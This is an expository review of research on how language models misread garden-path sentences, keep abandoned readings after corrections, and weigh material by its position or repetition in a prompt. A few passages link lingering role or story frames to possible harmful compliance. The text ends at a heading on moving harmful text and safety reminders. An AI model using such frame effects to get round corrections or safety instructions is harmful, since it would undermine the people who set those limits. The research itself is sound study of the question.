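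The disambiguating word raised this score by an average of 3.09 in causal models and 1.32 in masked ones. On NP/Z sentences, the averages were 6.18 and 2.51. Baitalik and Datta warn that causal and masked scores are not directly comparable, because the probabilities depend on different amounts of context and the models divide words into tokens differently. Measuring each model against its own score on the control sentence reduces this problem but does not remove it.

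Some difference is also to be expected, since a masked model fills in "ran" using the rest of the sentence. The masked models also differed greatly from one another. On NP/Z sentences, the increase was 4.33 for RoBERTa, while DeBERTa showed no reliable effect (−0.15).

All these models are small and date from 2018 to 2021. The causal group had only two sizes of GPT-2, because two other models failed checks for scoring errors. The study suggests that access to later text reduces the disruption, but it can't show by how much, or whether the same holds for large models.

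### Continuing the sentence

A model's surprisal at the disambiguating word comes from a prediction it made before processing that word, so it can't reflect any revision the word causes. The text a model writes next can. In *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, Cao and Schuler (2025) gave models the beginnings of 30 sentences like this one:

"The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill …"

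At first, "that he had arranged to pay" looks like the householder's message. The words "that the bill" show that it instead identifies which builder is meant, and that the message is about the bill. A model that has revised its analysis should continue with something like "was fair", while one that hasn't may write "in two weeks", as if the bill were what he had arranged to pay.

Cao and Schuler collected 50 continuations of each sentence opening from models in five families, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Larger models produced fewer grammatical continuations.

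This doesn't mean the small models were better at revising, since they may have relied only on the last few words and so had no early reading to give up. To check, Cao and Schuler removed the part of the sentence that made the ending grammatical, leaving "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill". Small models tended to continue as if "the bill" began a new clause, which doesn't fit the earlier words. Larger models more often continued as if "that" were a typing error.

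A larger model, then, may give more weight to the earlier text and treat the words that contradict it as a mistake. This is often sensible because real text contains mistakes, but it would also make a misleading opening harder to correct. The evidence for this covers only one construction and models from 2023 or earlier. In another test, the choice between "himself" and "herself" showed how the model had parsed the sentence. Larger models did worse, but the difference was only marginally significant. Cao and Schuler acknowledge that the trend could reverse in models larger than those they tested.

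### Asking what the sentence means

The most direct test is to ask a model about the sentence. Amouyal and colleagues gave people and models the same questions about 228 sentences. The garden-path sentences were of three kinds:

| Kind | Garden-path sentence |
|---|---|
| Plausible object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. |
| Implausible object | While the man hunted the child ran into the woods. |
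| Verb complete without an object | While the boy washed the dog barked loudly. |

Each sentence also had a counterpart with the clauses reversed, such as one in which the deer ran into the woods "while the man hunted". This removes the garden path but keeps the meaning. The critical question was "Did the man hunt the deer?", or its equivalent for the child or the dog. Replacing the deer with a child makes the wrong reading less believable. With "washed", as with "dressed" in Christianson and colleagues' experiments, a reader who parses the sentence correctly doesn't have to guess who was washed.

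People saw each word for 0.4 seconds, couldn't look back, and had five seconds to answer. Their 37.0% accuracy on the critical questions is an average over all three kinds in both clause orders. They did better with verbs like "wash", when the clauses were reversed, and when the object was implausible; plausibility mattered more than clause order.

Models received the whole sentence and the question together, after a few worked examples without garden paths. Their accuracy generally changed in the same direction as people's. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1-preview (released in September 2024), averaged 78%. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 74%. The strain of rapid reading can't explain the models' errors, because they had the full sentence and no time limit.

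### When "yes" is a reasonable answer

As in the earlier experiments with people, a "yes" to the deer question may be an inference instead of a misreading. The accurate answer is "not necessarily", but Amouyal and colleagues counted "no" as correct and "yes" as wrong.

People evidently make this inference often. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reports that, for just the sentences with plausible objects, human accuracy was 13.3% after the garden path and 19.1% after the reversed version, which had nothing to misread. The garden path therefore accounts for only about 6 percentage points of the 86.7% error rate.

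Paraphrases give better evidence of misreading in models. In their earlier study, Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." They counted a paraphrase as wrong if "deer" appeared in the same sentence as "hunted". Almost all the models scored above 90% on reversed sentences, so they rarely added the deer as an object merely because it was plausible. Every model did worse on garden-path sentences, which had the same meaning, so the word order must have led the models to attach the deer to the wrong verb.

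The models' yes-or-no answers agreed only moderately with their paraphrases. When a model paraphrased one garden-path sentence correctly and another incorrectly, it gave the correct answer a higher probability for the correctly paraphrased sentence about 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation. The answers evidently depend on something besides whether the model misread the sentence.

### Seven structures and a reasoning model

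In October 2025, Amouyal and colleagues published a comparison of 31 models on seven sentence structures. Four of the structures were garden paths. The other three were difficult for different reasons, such as the nested clauses in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the other structures.

Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly strain memory, which models have plenty of, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. If so, models would be particularly weak at revising an interpretation. But the results on their control sentences, which are paired with the same questions but contain no garden path, suggest another cause. The correct answer to each question below is "no".

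| Garden-path sentence and question | GPT-5, low effort | Control, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 45% | 80% | 81% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 65% | 98% | 94% |

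The percentages are averages over 40 or 45 sentences of each type. GPT-5 averaged about 65% on the four sets of garden-path controls, compared with 96% on the controls for the other three structures, so the garden-path questions were much harder even when the sentences contained no garden path. The garden-path structure lowered accuracy by a further 18 points on average.

For sentences like the deer example, accuracy was lower on the control, so GPT-5's errors there look like inference. The chef sentences are better evidence of misreading. GPT-5 almost never answered that the chef had hired someone when the sentence included "which was hired", but it was wrong about a third of the time without the words "which was".

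With more reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy on the chef sentences rose nearly to the level of the control, which suggests that the model found and corrected the misreading. Its accuracy on the deer sentences rose from 32% to 87%, although accuracy on the unambiguous control had been only 27% at low effort. Much of that gain probably came from interpreting the question more strictly, since better grammatical analysis alone wouldn't have raised accuracy so far above the control.

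Small models often did worse with reasoning. The smallest, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, lost 35 points on the deer sentences. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study. Given its scores at high effort, the strongest systems of late 2026 are unlikely to misread sentences this short when they reason before answering.

The length of a model's written reasoning may also seem to work like a person's reading time. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a test of this on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On 114 pairs of sentences from Amouyal and colleagues' first study, the model's reasoning was usually about 200 to 300 tokens longer for the garden path than for the reversed version. The model also wrote more about the sentences that people found harder.

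But the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and human accuracy was −0.54 for garden paths and −0.60 for reversed sentences. If the length measured recovery from a misreading, the correlation should be weaker for reversed sentences, where there is no misreading to recover from. The model also repeated itself, and even in a control sentence it debated at length whether a verb took an object. It had already processed the whole sentence before its reasoning began. The extra text is therefore more like a person rereading and deliberating than like the pause at "ran".

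### What a correct answer leaves open

A model that answers "no" to the deer question may never have favoured the wrong reading, or it may have favoured that reading and then dropped it. It may also still represent both readings and use the correct one for this question. Its training data may even have included the sentence with an explanation, since about half of the sentence sets in Amouyal and colleagues' first study come from an experiment published in 2001.

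These possibilities would matter later in a longer text, because a wrong reading that is still present could influence the next paragraph even after the model has answered correctly. Asking the model again wouldn't show whether the wrong reading is still present, because the question itself could bring back an abandoned reading. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal states or measure the reading's effect on later text, as Ding did.

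## What remains in a model after a reading is corrected

After "ran" rules out the first reading of the deer sentence, a model can use either its old states for "the deer" or the newer ones. Ding tested which states models use in 24 open models, whose internal states anyone can inspect. The models had between 124 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Ding adapted the experiment in which people read a garden-path sentence and then finished a new one.

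### Measuring the abandoned reading

Each test began with a complete sentence, called the prime. After it came the start of an unrelated sentence, such as "While the nurse washed". The two had no content words in common, so the model couldn't score well by repeating itself. Ding then compared two ways of continuing:

L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

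A comma after "baby" makes the baby the object of "washed", while a comma after "washed" makes the baby start a new clause. L is therefore the model's preference for the object version, in nats. If that version is three times as likely as the other, L is ln 3, or about 1.1.

A model that still has the object reading of "the deer" should have a higher L after the garden path. But L could also rise because the garden path lacks a comma and the model copies the omission, or because a verb like "hunted" makes the model more likely to predict objects in general. Ding used matched primes to remove both effects. The values of L in this table are invented.

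| Prime | What it controls for | L |
|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | (the garden path itself) | 1.5 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Same verb, no misreading | 0.4 |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | Missing comma, but "slept" can't take an object | 0.6 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Same verb as the line above, with a comma | 0.2 |
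| While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | The man really does hunt the deer | 1.7 |

With "hunted", leaving out the comma raises L by 1.1. With "slept", it raises L by 0.4, although nobody can read "the deer" as the object of "slept". That 0.4 must come from the missing comma, and the remainder is the residue, the influence of the abandoned analysis on later text:

residue = (1.5 − 0.4) − (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.7 nats

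Each bracket compares sentences with the same verb, so the verb's own effect cancels. The same calculation gives 0.9 nats when the garden path is replaced with the last prime in the table, in which the deer really is the object. The residue in this example is 78% of that effect.

### How much the models kept

The measured figures are close to the invented ones. Across the 22 models that took every priming test, the residue averaged 0.72 nats, or 76% of the effect of a true object. A shift of that size roughly doubles the odds that the model makes the baby an object.

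Larger size did not eliminate the residue, which was 0.16 nats in GPT-2, the smallest model, and 0.52 in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest. Only Pythia-160M had no reliable residue. On a separate group of sentences that Ding set aside until the analysis was settled, the residue was positive in all 22 models but smaller, with a median of 0.36 nats.

Two further primes tested other explanations. The first, "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", also lacks a comma, but "they" can't be an object. Using this sentence as the baseline still left 0.47 nats, so about two thirds of the residue depends on a noun phrase that could have been the object. The second, "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", contains the string "hunted the deer" but doesn't allow the object reading. Its effect was typically 12% as large as the garden path's, but 45% as large in Llama-3.1-70B. So in some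 of the stronger models, neighbouring words can produce part of the effect even when the grammar of the whole sentence rules out the reading.

The residue also affects what models write. When 12 models completed the new sentences freely, it raised the share of completions with an object by 5 percentage points on average.

### Adaptation, an effect in the opposite direction

After wrongly reading a noun as an object, a model might also assign objects a lower probability the next time. Ding found this effect too and calls it adaptation. It appears mainly in the surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried". The residue should raise that surprisal by favoring "the baby" as the object of "washed", and adaptation should lower it. On average the two nearly cancelled, leaving a net effect of 0.05 nats.

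Ding used two properties of the prime to test whether the old analysis stays active or the model learns from its error. The prime's effect should grow with the probability the model gave to an object after "hunted" if the old analysis stays active, and with how surprising "ran" was if the model learns from its error. These two properties were only weakly correlated across sentences. A higher probability of an object made "cried" more surprising in all 22 models, while a more surprising "ran" made "cried" less surprising in 21 of them.

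Ding then kept "While the man hunted the deer" fixed and varied only what followed, which changed how surprising the correction was without changing the misreading. More surprising continuations produced more adaptation in the three models where the earlier analysis predicted this effect, and made almost no difference in the two where it didn't.

In the reverse manipulation, Ding added background sentences, such as one about the man tracking the deer since dawn, to make the models expect an object more strongly. The test was valid only if these sentences raised that expectation in more than 70% of the sentence sets, but they did so in only 48% to 64%. The evidence that models retain more of an early reading when they commit to it more firmly is therefore correlational.

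Adaptation also complicates the comparison with people. People in the experiment finished the new sentence with an object slightly more often after a garden path than after the version with a comma. The residue appears reversed in Llama-3.1-70B, which used an object 17.6 percentage points less often after the garden path, because the models had begun to write garden-path sentences of their own. These made up as much as 29% of one model's completions. A completion like "the baby cried" has no object, so it lowers the measured residue. Without these completions, all 12 models used more objects after the garden path, as people do.

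### Which states later text reads

To find the source of the residue, Ding used activation patching, which replaces internal states with those from another input to test their effect. Ding replaced the states for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is already the subject. When the model then read the sentence about the nurse, it could attend to the new states for "the deer" and the original states for everything else. In a separate run, Ding replaced the states for "ran into the woods" instead. The table gives the share of the residue that remained in five of the nine models tested.

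| Model | "the deer" replaced | "ran into the woods" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% |

In the two largest models, almost all of the residue came from the states for "the deer", although the estimates are uncertain enough that about a fifth of it could remain after those states are replaced. Replacing the later clause nearly doubled the residue, probably because that clause carried the adaptation that had been reducing it. Consistent with this explanation, "cried" became less surprising in all nine models when Ding replaced "the deer" and more surprising when Ding replaced the later clause.

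The replacement removed the residue because it changed the deer from object to subject, not just because states from another text disrupted the model. When the new states came from a context where the deer still looked like the object, 70% to 111% of the residue remained.

These models had therefore computed something about the correct analysis, and it influenced later text. But it didn't replace the old analysis, which was still available to them from the earlier tokens.

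### Features for both readings

Both readings are present in the model even before the disambiguating word. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine two small models. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break an internal state down into many features, some of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as the subject of a clause.

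Given "After the politician signed the bill", Pythia-70m activated features for "the bill" both as the object of "signed" and as the subject of a new clause, but its predictions favored the object reading. When Hanna and Mueller turned the object features off and the subject features up, its predictions favored the subject reading instead. Changing randomly chosen features did not have this effect. So the model was using the object and subject features to predict the next word.

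Gemma-2-2b correctly answered 71% to 83% of comprehension questions about complete garden-path sentences, depending on the construction. If it had reached those answers by repairing its first analysis, the grammatical features used in that analysis should have mattered again. The overlap between the two sets of features was 0% for NP/S sentences and 0.2% for NP/Z sentences. Many of the features that mattered for the questions simply favoured "yes" or "no".

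Hanna and Mueller also found no new grammatical features that would indicate a new analysis, and they concluded that the model neither repairs its old analysis nor builds a new one when it answers. Their method could have missed some features, because those it identified reproduce the models' behaviour imperfectly. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, Pythia's feature sets scored 0.20 for NP/S sentences and 3.48 for NP/Z.

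Still, this may help explain why Ding found no positive link between a model's answers about a sentence and the residue the sentence leaves. If a model answers from features unrelated to its grammatical analysis, it can be right while the old analysis remains active, or wrong for reasons unrelated to that analysis.

### Plain corrections

Changes to instructions and stories in a prompt are usually stated explicitly, which makes them closer to corrections than to garden paths. Ding therefore built 200 items such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The text continued "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of Thursday and Monday. In a control version, the first sentence was about a dinner on Thursday, so the model had seen "Thursday" equally often but never as the day of the meeting.

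In eight of nine models, the old value shifted predictions towards itself by 0.6 to 2.3 nats relative to this control. A shift of that size multiplies the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" by about 1.8 to 10.

Even so, the answer may not change. Suppose that in the control, "Monday" is 50 times as likely as "Thursday". A pull of 1 nat towards "Thursday" reduces that to 18 times. A model that always picks the likelier day still outputs "Monday", and one that samples between the two days outputs "Thursday" about 5% of the time instead of 2%. If "Monday" had been only twice as likely, the same pull would have made "Thursday" the likelier answer. The old value becomes the likelier answer only when its pull exceeds the correct value's lead in the control. The measurement shows only that the eight models leaned towards the old value more than in the control, although Ding's discussion describes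 them as still preferring it.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which moved away from the old value by 2.2 nats. The same model without instruction training showed a pull of 1.35. But instruction training doesn't reliably remove the pull, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still showed a pull of 1.8.

The old value reached the answer by different routes in different models. In six models, its influence persisted when Ding blocked the answer from attending to the original statement, but not when Ding blocked every later token from doing so. The value had evidently passed into the states of later tokens, including those of the correction. In the other three models, Llama-3.1-70B and the 7B and 32B base versions of Qwen2.5, the answer drew on the original statement directly, since the influence halved or disappeared when Ding blocked only the answer's attention to it.

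Ding had expected the states of the overridden statement to carry the pull, as the states of "the deer" carry the residue. If so, replacing them with states computed after the label "Mistake:" should have weakened the pull, but at least 72% of it remained in every model. Several predictions that Ding recorded in advance failed, including this one and the prediction that the effects of expectation and surprise would extend to NP/S sentences.

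The items came from ten templates, and Ding tested no closed commercial models because the method requires exact probabilities and access to internal states. None of the prompts was adversarial. A role or a story extends over many sentences and affects how a model should treat the rest of the prompt, whereas "Thursday" is one word with one replacement. The experiments make it plausible that a cancelled frame stays active, but they don't measure how often it would lead to harmful compliance.

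### When the old value wins

Models sometimes answer with a value they should have dropped. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models dialogues in which a person's preference changed several times, then asked for the current one. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference, its internal states still contained the current one. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from those states, gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8%, compared with about 3% to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

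Guo and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simplified one-layer model that copies whichever value it attends to. If s is the attention score of each value, then

P(current) / P(any old value) = exp(s_current) / Σ exp(s_old)

If the current value scores 1 point higher than each old one, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in its favour against a single old value. Against five, they are 2.7 to 5, and the model returns an outdated value 65% of the time. The old values together outweigh the current one, even though it still has the highest score and the model hasn't lost any information.

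If frames compete in the same way, an opening that restates a role on every page would be harder to override than one that states it once, even if the repetition adds no information. Unlike digging-in in the particle filter, this effect wouldn't depend on losing analyses. However, Guo and colleagues tested preferences and other values, not frames.

Stronger models handle simple updates much better. After 256 changes to one value, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Chattaraj and Raj (2026) also found large differences between models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. All 39 models they tested recalled the first of many values better than the latest, though Claude 4.5 Opus did so only slightly.

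Newer models still make many errors on harder updates. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 warehouse and software logs with 2,048 linked operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, but both answered all 40 correctly when a summary of the current state replaced the log. Such logs require a model to work through a long chain of changes, so these errors are weak evidence about whether it would follow a single clear correction.

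### Adding a correction or deleting the mistake

Adding a correction to the end of a prompt leaves the model's earlier states unchanged. If the mistake is deleted instead, the system has to reprocess the text that followed, because the old states of that text may also reflect the mistake. *KVEraser* (2026) describes the vectors stored for text after a deleted passage as "contaminated" by it.

Ding inferred from the patching results that adding a correction is weaker than deleting the mistake, without testing deletion. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, made the comparison directly. They gave models a set of records, some of which later records replaced. For example, an early record names one person as the creator of a comic-book character and a later one names another. The model then had to say who employs the creator, either now or according to the earlier records.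 These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Treatment of the old record | Correct about the present | Correct about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place, with the update after it | 81.8% | 97.0% |
| Hidden, but later states kept | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Deleted, and the remaining text reprocessed | 92.8% | 41.3% |

Hiding the old record barely helped with questions about the present, while deleting it and reprocessing the rest added 11 percentage points. Deletion also shortens the text, which might help by itself, but Zhou and colleagues got a similar gain when they recomputed the later states without moving any tokens. They got no gain when they moved the tokens without recomputing the states. Much of the old record's influence had therefore spread to the states of the text after it, as it did in most of Ding's models.

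Labelling something as wrong doesn't remove its influence. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave models incorrect solutions to problems and asked them to check each one before solving the problem themselves. On 13 difficult competition problems, one wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 18.8%, and GPT-5's from 87.5% to 81.7%. In further tests, accuracy still fell on most tasks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong, and the new attempts resembled the wrong solution in structure. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that telling models to ignore earlier input did little to stop them from answering with values that had since been overwritten. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that internal changes remained partly in place in a model that criticised its own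 earlier replies.

In some models, however, a reminder is nearly enough to fix the model's answers. When Guo and colleagues restated the current preference just before the question, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 5.4% to 98.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 65.4%, but reached 88.6% when they instead shifted the model's attention towards the current value.

Deleting text that is wrong in one respect can also remove information the model still needs. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a record gave a duration in hours, and an update changed the number but told the model to keep the earlier unit. When they deleted the whole record, Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer to 3 of 60 such questions. When they hid only the old number, it answered all 60. In the lighthouse example, deleting the stage directions would remove the role along with any facts about the lighthouse that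 the museum leaflet was supposed to use.

The record of a mistake is also useful when the mistake has had consequences. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which take actions through software as well as writing text. An agent that has mistakenly sent invitations for Thursday needs to know it sent them, or it won't know to send a correction.

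## Does it matter where in the prompt the frame stands?

A frame usually opens a prompt, and any contradiction comes later. If a model sticks with the frame, it may do so because of the frame's content or merely because the frame came first. To separate these explanations, researchers keep the content fixed and change its order. Material has more influence when it comes earlier if there is a primacy effect, and when it comes later if there is a recency effect.

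### Why a causal model could favour the opening

In a causal model, every later token can attend to the opening, but only the last few tokens can attend to the end. The opening's advantage can grow from layer to layer, because later tokens also carry information from earlier ones. Suppose a prompt has four equal parts, and each part attends equally to itself and to each part before it. The table shows how much of the last part's state then comes from each part.

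| Layers | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

In the first layer, the state at part 4 becomes an equal average of all four parts. In the second, it becomes an equal average of the four new states, all of which contain something from part 1 but only one of which contains anything from part 4.

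Real models don't attend equally to everything. Each layer also adds to a token's state instead of replacing it, which preserves more of the recent text, and training can teach a model to attend to useful material wherever it appears. So the calculation is a reason to expect primacy, but we can't use it to predict how large the effect will be or whether it remains after training.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models from scratch to recall lists of 64 random nouns in any order. They shuffled the target answers, so nothing in the training data favoured starting with the first word. Two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model learned to recall nearly every word, but they still tended to start from the beginning of the list. A recurrent network, an older design that also reads from left to right, did the same. T5, whose encoder reads the whole list in both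 directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere.

The recurrent network in this experiment also had a separate encoder and decoder, so that feature alone can't explain why T5 differed. But the experiment compared only one model of each kind, and T5 differs from the recurrent network in more than its direction of reading.

Salvatore and colleagues also examined attention sinks, which are tokens at the very start of a text that attract a great deal of attention but carry little meaning. When they disrupted the sinks, the primacy effect disappeared and recall of the list as a whole got worse, but recall of the last few words was unaffected. Because sinks cover only the first few tokens and a frame can run for pages, they might explain the extra influence of a frame's opening words, but probably not any extra influence of its third paragraph.

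### What became of "lost in the middle"

In 2023, Nelson Liu and others reported that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of a long prompt, and worst when it was in the middle. The finding became known as "lost in the middle". People show the same U-shaped pattern when they recall a list.

Salvatore and colleagues produced the U-shape by choosing what to train models on. Models trained to recall only the last few words of a list developed a recency effect. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks remembered the two ends of the list better than the middle. The larger Llama model still recalled almost everything, but it now started from either end. The U-shape therefore depends on the training tasks and the model's capability, and isn't a fixed property of long prompts.

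More recent evidence shows a different pattern. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture, a question about it and ten passages. One passage contained the answer, and the other nine were wrong passages that a search system had ranked as relevant. Only the position of the right passage changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of one set of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last.

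Across three models and two sets of questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher when the right passage came first than when it came last. Accuracy rose again toward the last position in only one of the six combinations. The gap was at least as large when Liu and colleagues removed the pictures, so the pictures didn't cause it. When the first passage already contained the answer, adding a second passage with the answer further down helped little.

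The gap was 14.5 points in a model with 3 billion parameters, 16.5 in one with 7 billion and 10.5 in one with 32 billion. The largest model improved mainly on passages in the middle and at the end. All three are open models much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Guo and colleagues found that strong models, GPT-5 and Gemini, can still use a plain update that comes late in the prompt. As of late 2026, position still affects how well many models use their prompts, but "lost in the middle" is no longer a reliable general description of the effect.

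### When two documents disagree

In those experiments, one passage was right, but a frame and its contradiction are more like two documents that give different instructions. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, tested this case on a small version of Google's Gemma 4. In each test, the model read two short documents recommending different options, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and then had to choose one of the options.

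A model might prefer "Agile" just because it is a more likely word. Fitch therefore ran each pair in four versions, swapping which document came first and which word it recommended. Averaging across the four versions cancels the preference for a word and gives separate estimates of the effects of position and of how each document describes its source.

The model favoured the first document in all ten conditions, but how strongly depended on the wording. Moving the document recommending a word from second place to first multiplied the odds of that word by 1.4 in one condition and by 5.9 in another, although the disagreement between the documents was the same. The effect was largest when the two documents were identical except for the recommended word. Fitch concludes that the size of a primacy effect is a property of the prompt template, not of the model.

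The description of the source mattered more than position. In the cleanest condition, one document presented itself as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update. Being the update raised a word's log-odds by 1.054 nats, while coming second lowered them by 0.265. Adding the two gives

The log-odds are 1.054 + 0.265 = 1.319 nats (odds of about 3.7 to 1) when the update is placed first, and 1.054 − 0.265 = 0.789 nats (odds of about 2.2 to 1) when it is placed second.

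So the model usually followed the update, even in the weaker position. A contradiction that makes clear the situation has changed might likewise outweigh an opening frame's advantage. But the experiment used only 13 pairs of project-management terms and very short documents, and nobody was trying to mislead the model.

Order has smaller effects when a model has to combine several sources instead of choosing between them. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. Ma gave the model each set in all six orders, with instructions to represent every side fairly. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but whether an article came second or third made no difference.

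Position explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in that measure. It had no reliable effect on how many words the summary shared with each article, or on how well the article supported the summary's statements. The summaries leaned slightly towards the first article without ignoring the others, and Ma suggests that the measure of factual support may be too insensitive to detect this.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given a list of experimental results. Reordering the results should not change the probability. Among the models they had trained for the task, the largest primacy bias (extra weight on earlier results) was 1.01 decibans, where 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten. That bias multiplies the odds by about 1.26, enough to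 move a probability from 50% to 56%. Models that reasoned in writing before answering had a bias about half a deciban smaller.

### Five biased turns among fifty

One experiment seems to contradict a general primacy rule. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied whether earlier verdicts in a conversation affect a model's next one. Models judged, for example, whether a piece of code was ready for use, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of verdicts on other code. The score is the change in the probability of the most common earlier verdict.

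Temkit tested position by placing five turns with mostly "no" verdicts among 45 turns split evenly between "yes" and "no". The score was −0.36 with the five turns at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread out. These differences are well within what chance would produce, and Temkit concludes that position doesn't matter.

The filler alone could have produced this result, which makes it weaker than it looks. In another part of the study, 50 evenly split turns with no biased run moved the same two models by −0.30 and −0.45 on code review, an average of about −0.38. The five biased turns may therefore have added nothing in any position, and an experiment can't show that their position is unimportant without first showing that they have an effect.

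The direction of the effect is also unclear. Temkit describes it as a shift towards "no", but under the study's formula, a negative score after mostly "no" verdicts means fewer "no" answers. When Temkit measured the models' probabilities directly, "yes" became more likely after either kind of history. The position test used only 21 pieces of code and two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B.

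The larger experiment, with 12 models, is more informative about length. Five turns of lopsided history had about the same effect as fifty. This suggests that a longer history doesn't automatically entrench a model, at least within that range, although Llama's probabilities did keep shifting.

### Sending the prompt twice

If order matters because early tokens can't draw on later ones, repeating the prompt should help. When the deer sentence appears twice, the first "deer" can't draw on "ran", but the second can, because the first copy of "ran" comes before it. Every token in the second copy can draw on the whole prompt.

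In early 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested prompt repetition on seven commercial and open models. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only about three or four significant improvements and as many significant losses.

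Two details support the causal explanation. Adding full stops until the prompt was as long as two copies did not help, so the extra length wasn't responsible for the gains. The gains were also larger when the answer options came before the question. In that order, a model processes the first copy of the options without the question as context, and can use the question to interpret them only in the second copy.

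The largest gain came on a task with the same problem, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite received 50 names before the instruction to give the 25th. Repetition raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt brought five improvements, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because models often start their reasoning by restating parts of the prompt, which already gives them a second reading.

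A later study, *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found a less uniform benefit. Full repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 66.9 to 68.5, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5 to 60.3. Repeating only the 15% of tokens with the highest estimated surprisal kept most of the gain, with an average of 68.3. The disambiguating word in a garden-path sentence would be a natural candidate for this selective repetition.

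Adding a summary of the prompt instead of repeating it raised the average to 67.9. So part of the gain from repetition may come from having the important content close to the answer rather than from reading it with the whole prompt in view. That would be a recency effect, which the causal explanation doesn't depend on.

Repeating text more times doesn't always make a model more likely to use it. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, put up to 30 copies of a single word before a new sentence and measured how likely models were to use the word there. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability peaked at 22% after three copies and fell to 6.5% after 30. All 13 models showed some decline from the peak for individual words. A frame that recurs on every page is very different from a word repeated 30 times in a row, but the result is a reason not to assume that each restatement adds the same amount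 of influence.

Repeating a prompt is like looking back at a sentence, since both allow early words to be read with later ones in mind. But Frazier and Rayner's readers often looked back at the ambiguous phrase because "seems" had revealed a problem there. Repetition copies the whole prompt, whether or not the model has misread any of it. A model that quotes the relevant line while reasoning comes closer to what those readers did.

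The first copy's states also remain available, so the model can still draw on the original misreading. The second copy repeats the misleading opening along with the contradiction. If a prompt sets up a play and cancels it on the last page, sending the prompt twice puts the stage directions after the cancellation, where the model could read them as a new start. The experiments on repetition used ordinary questions with correct answers, so they don't show whether repetition would help a model abandon a frame.

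### Moving harmful text and safety reminders

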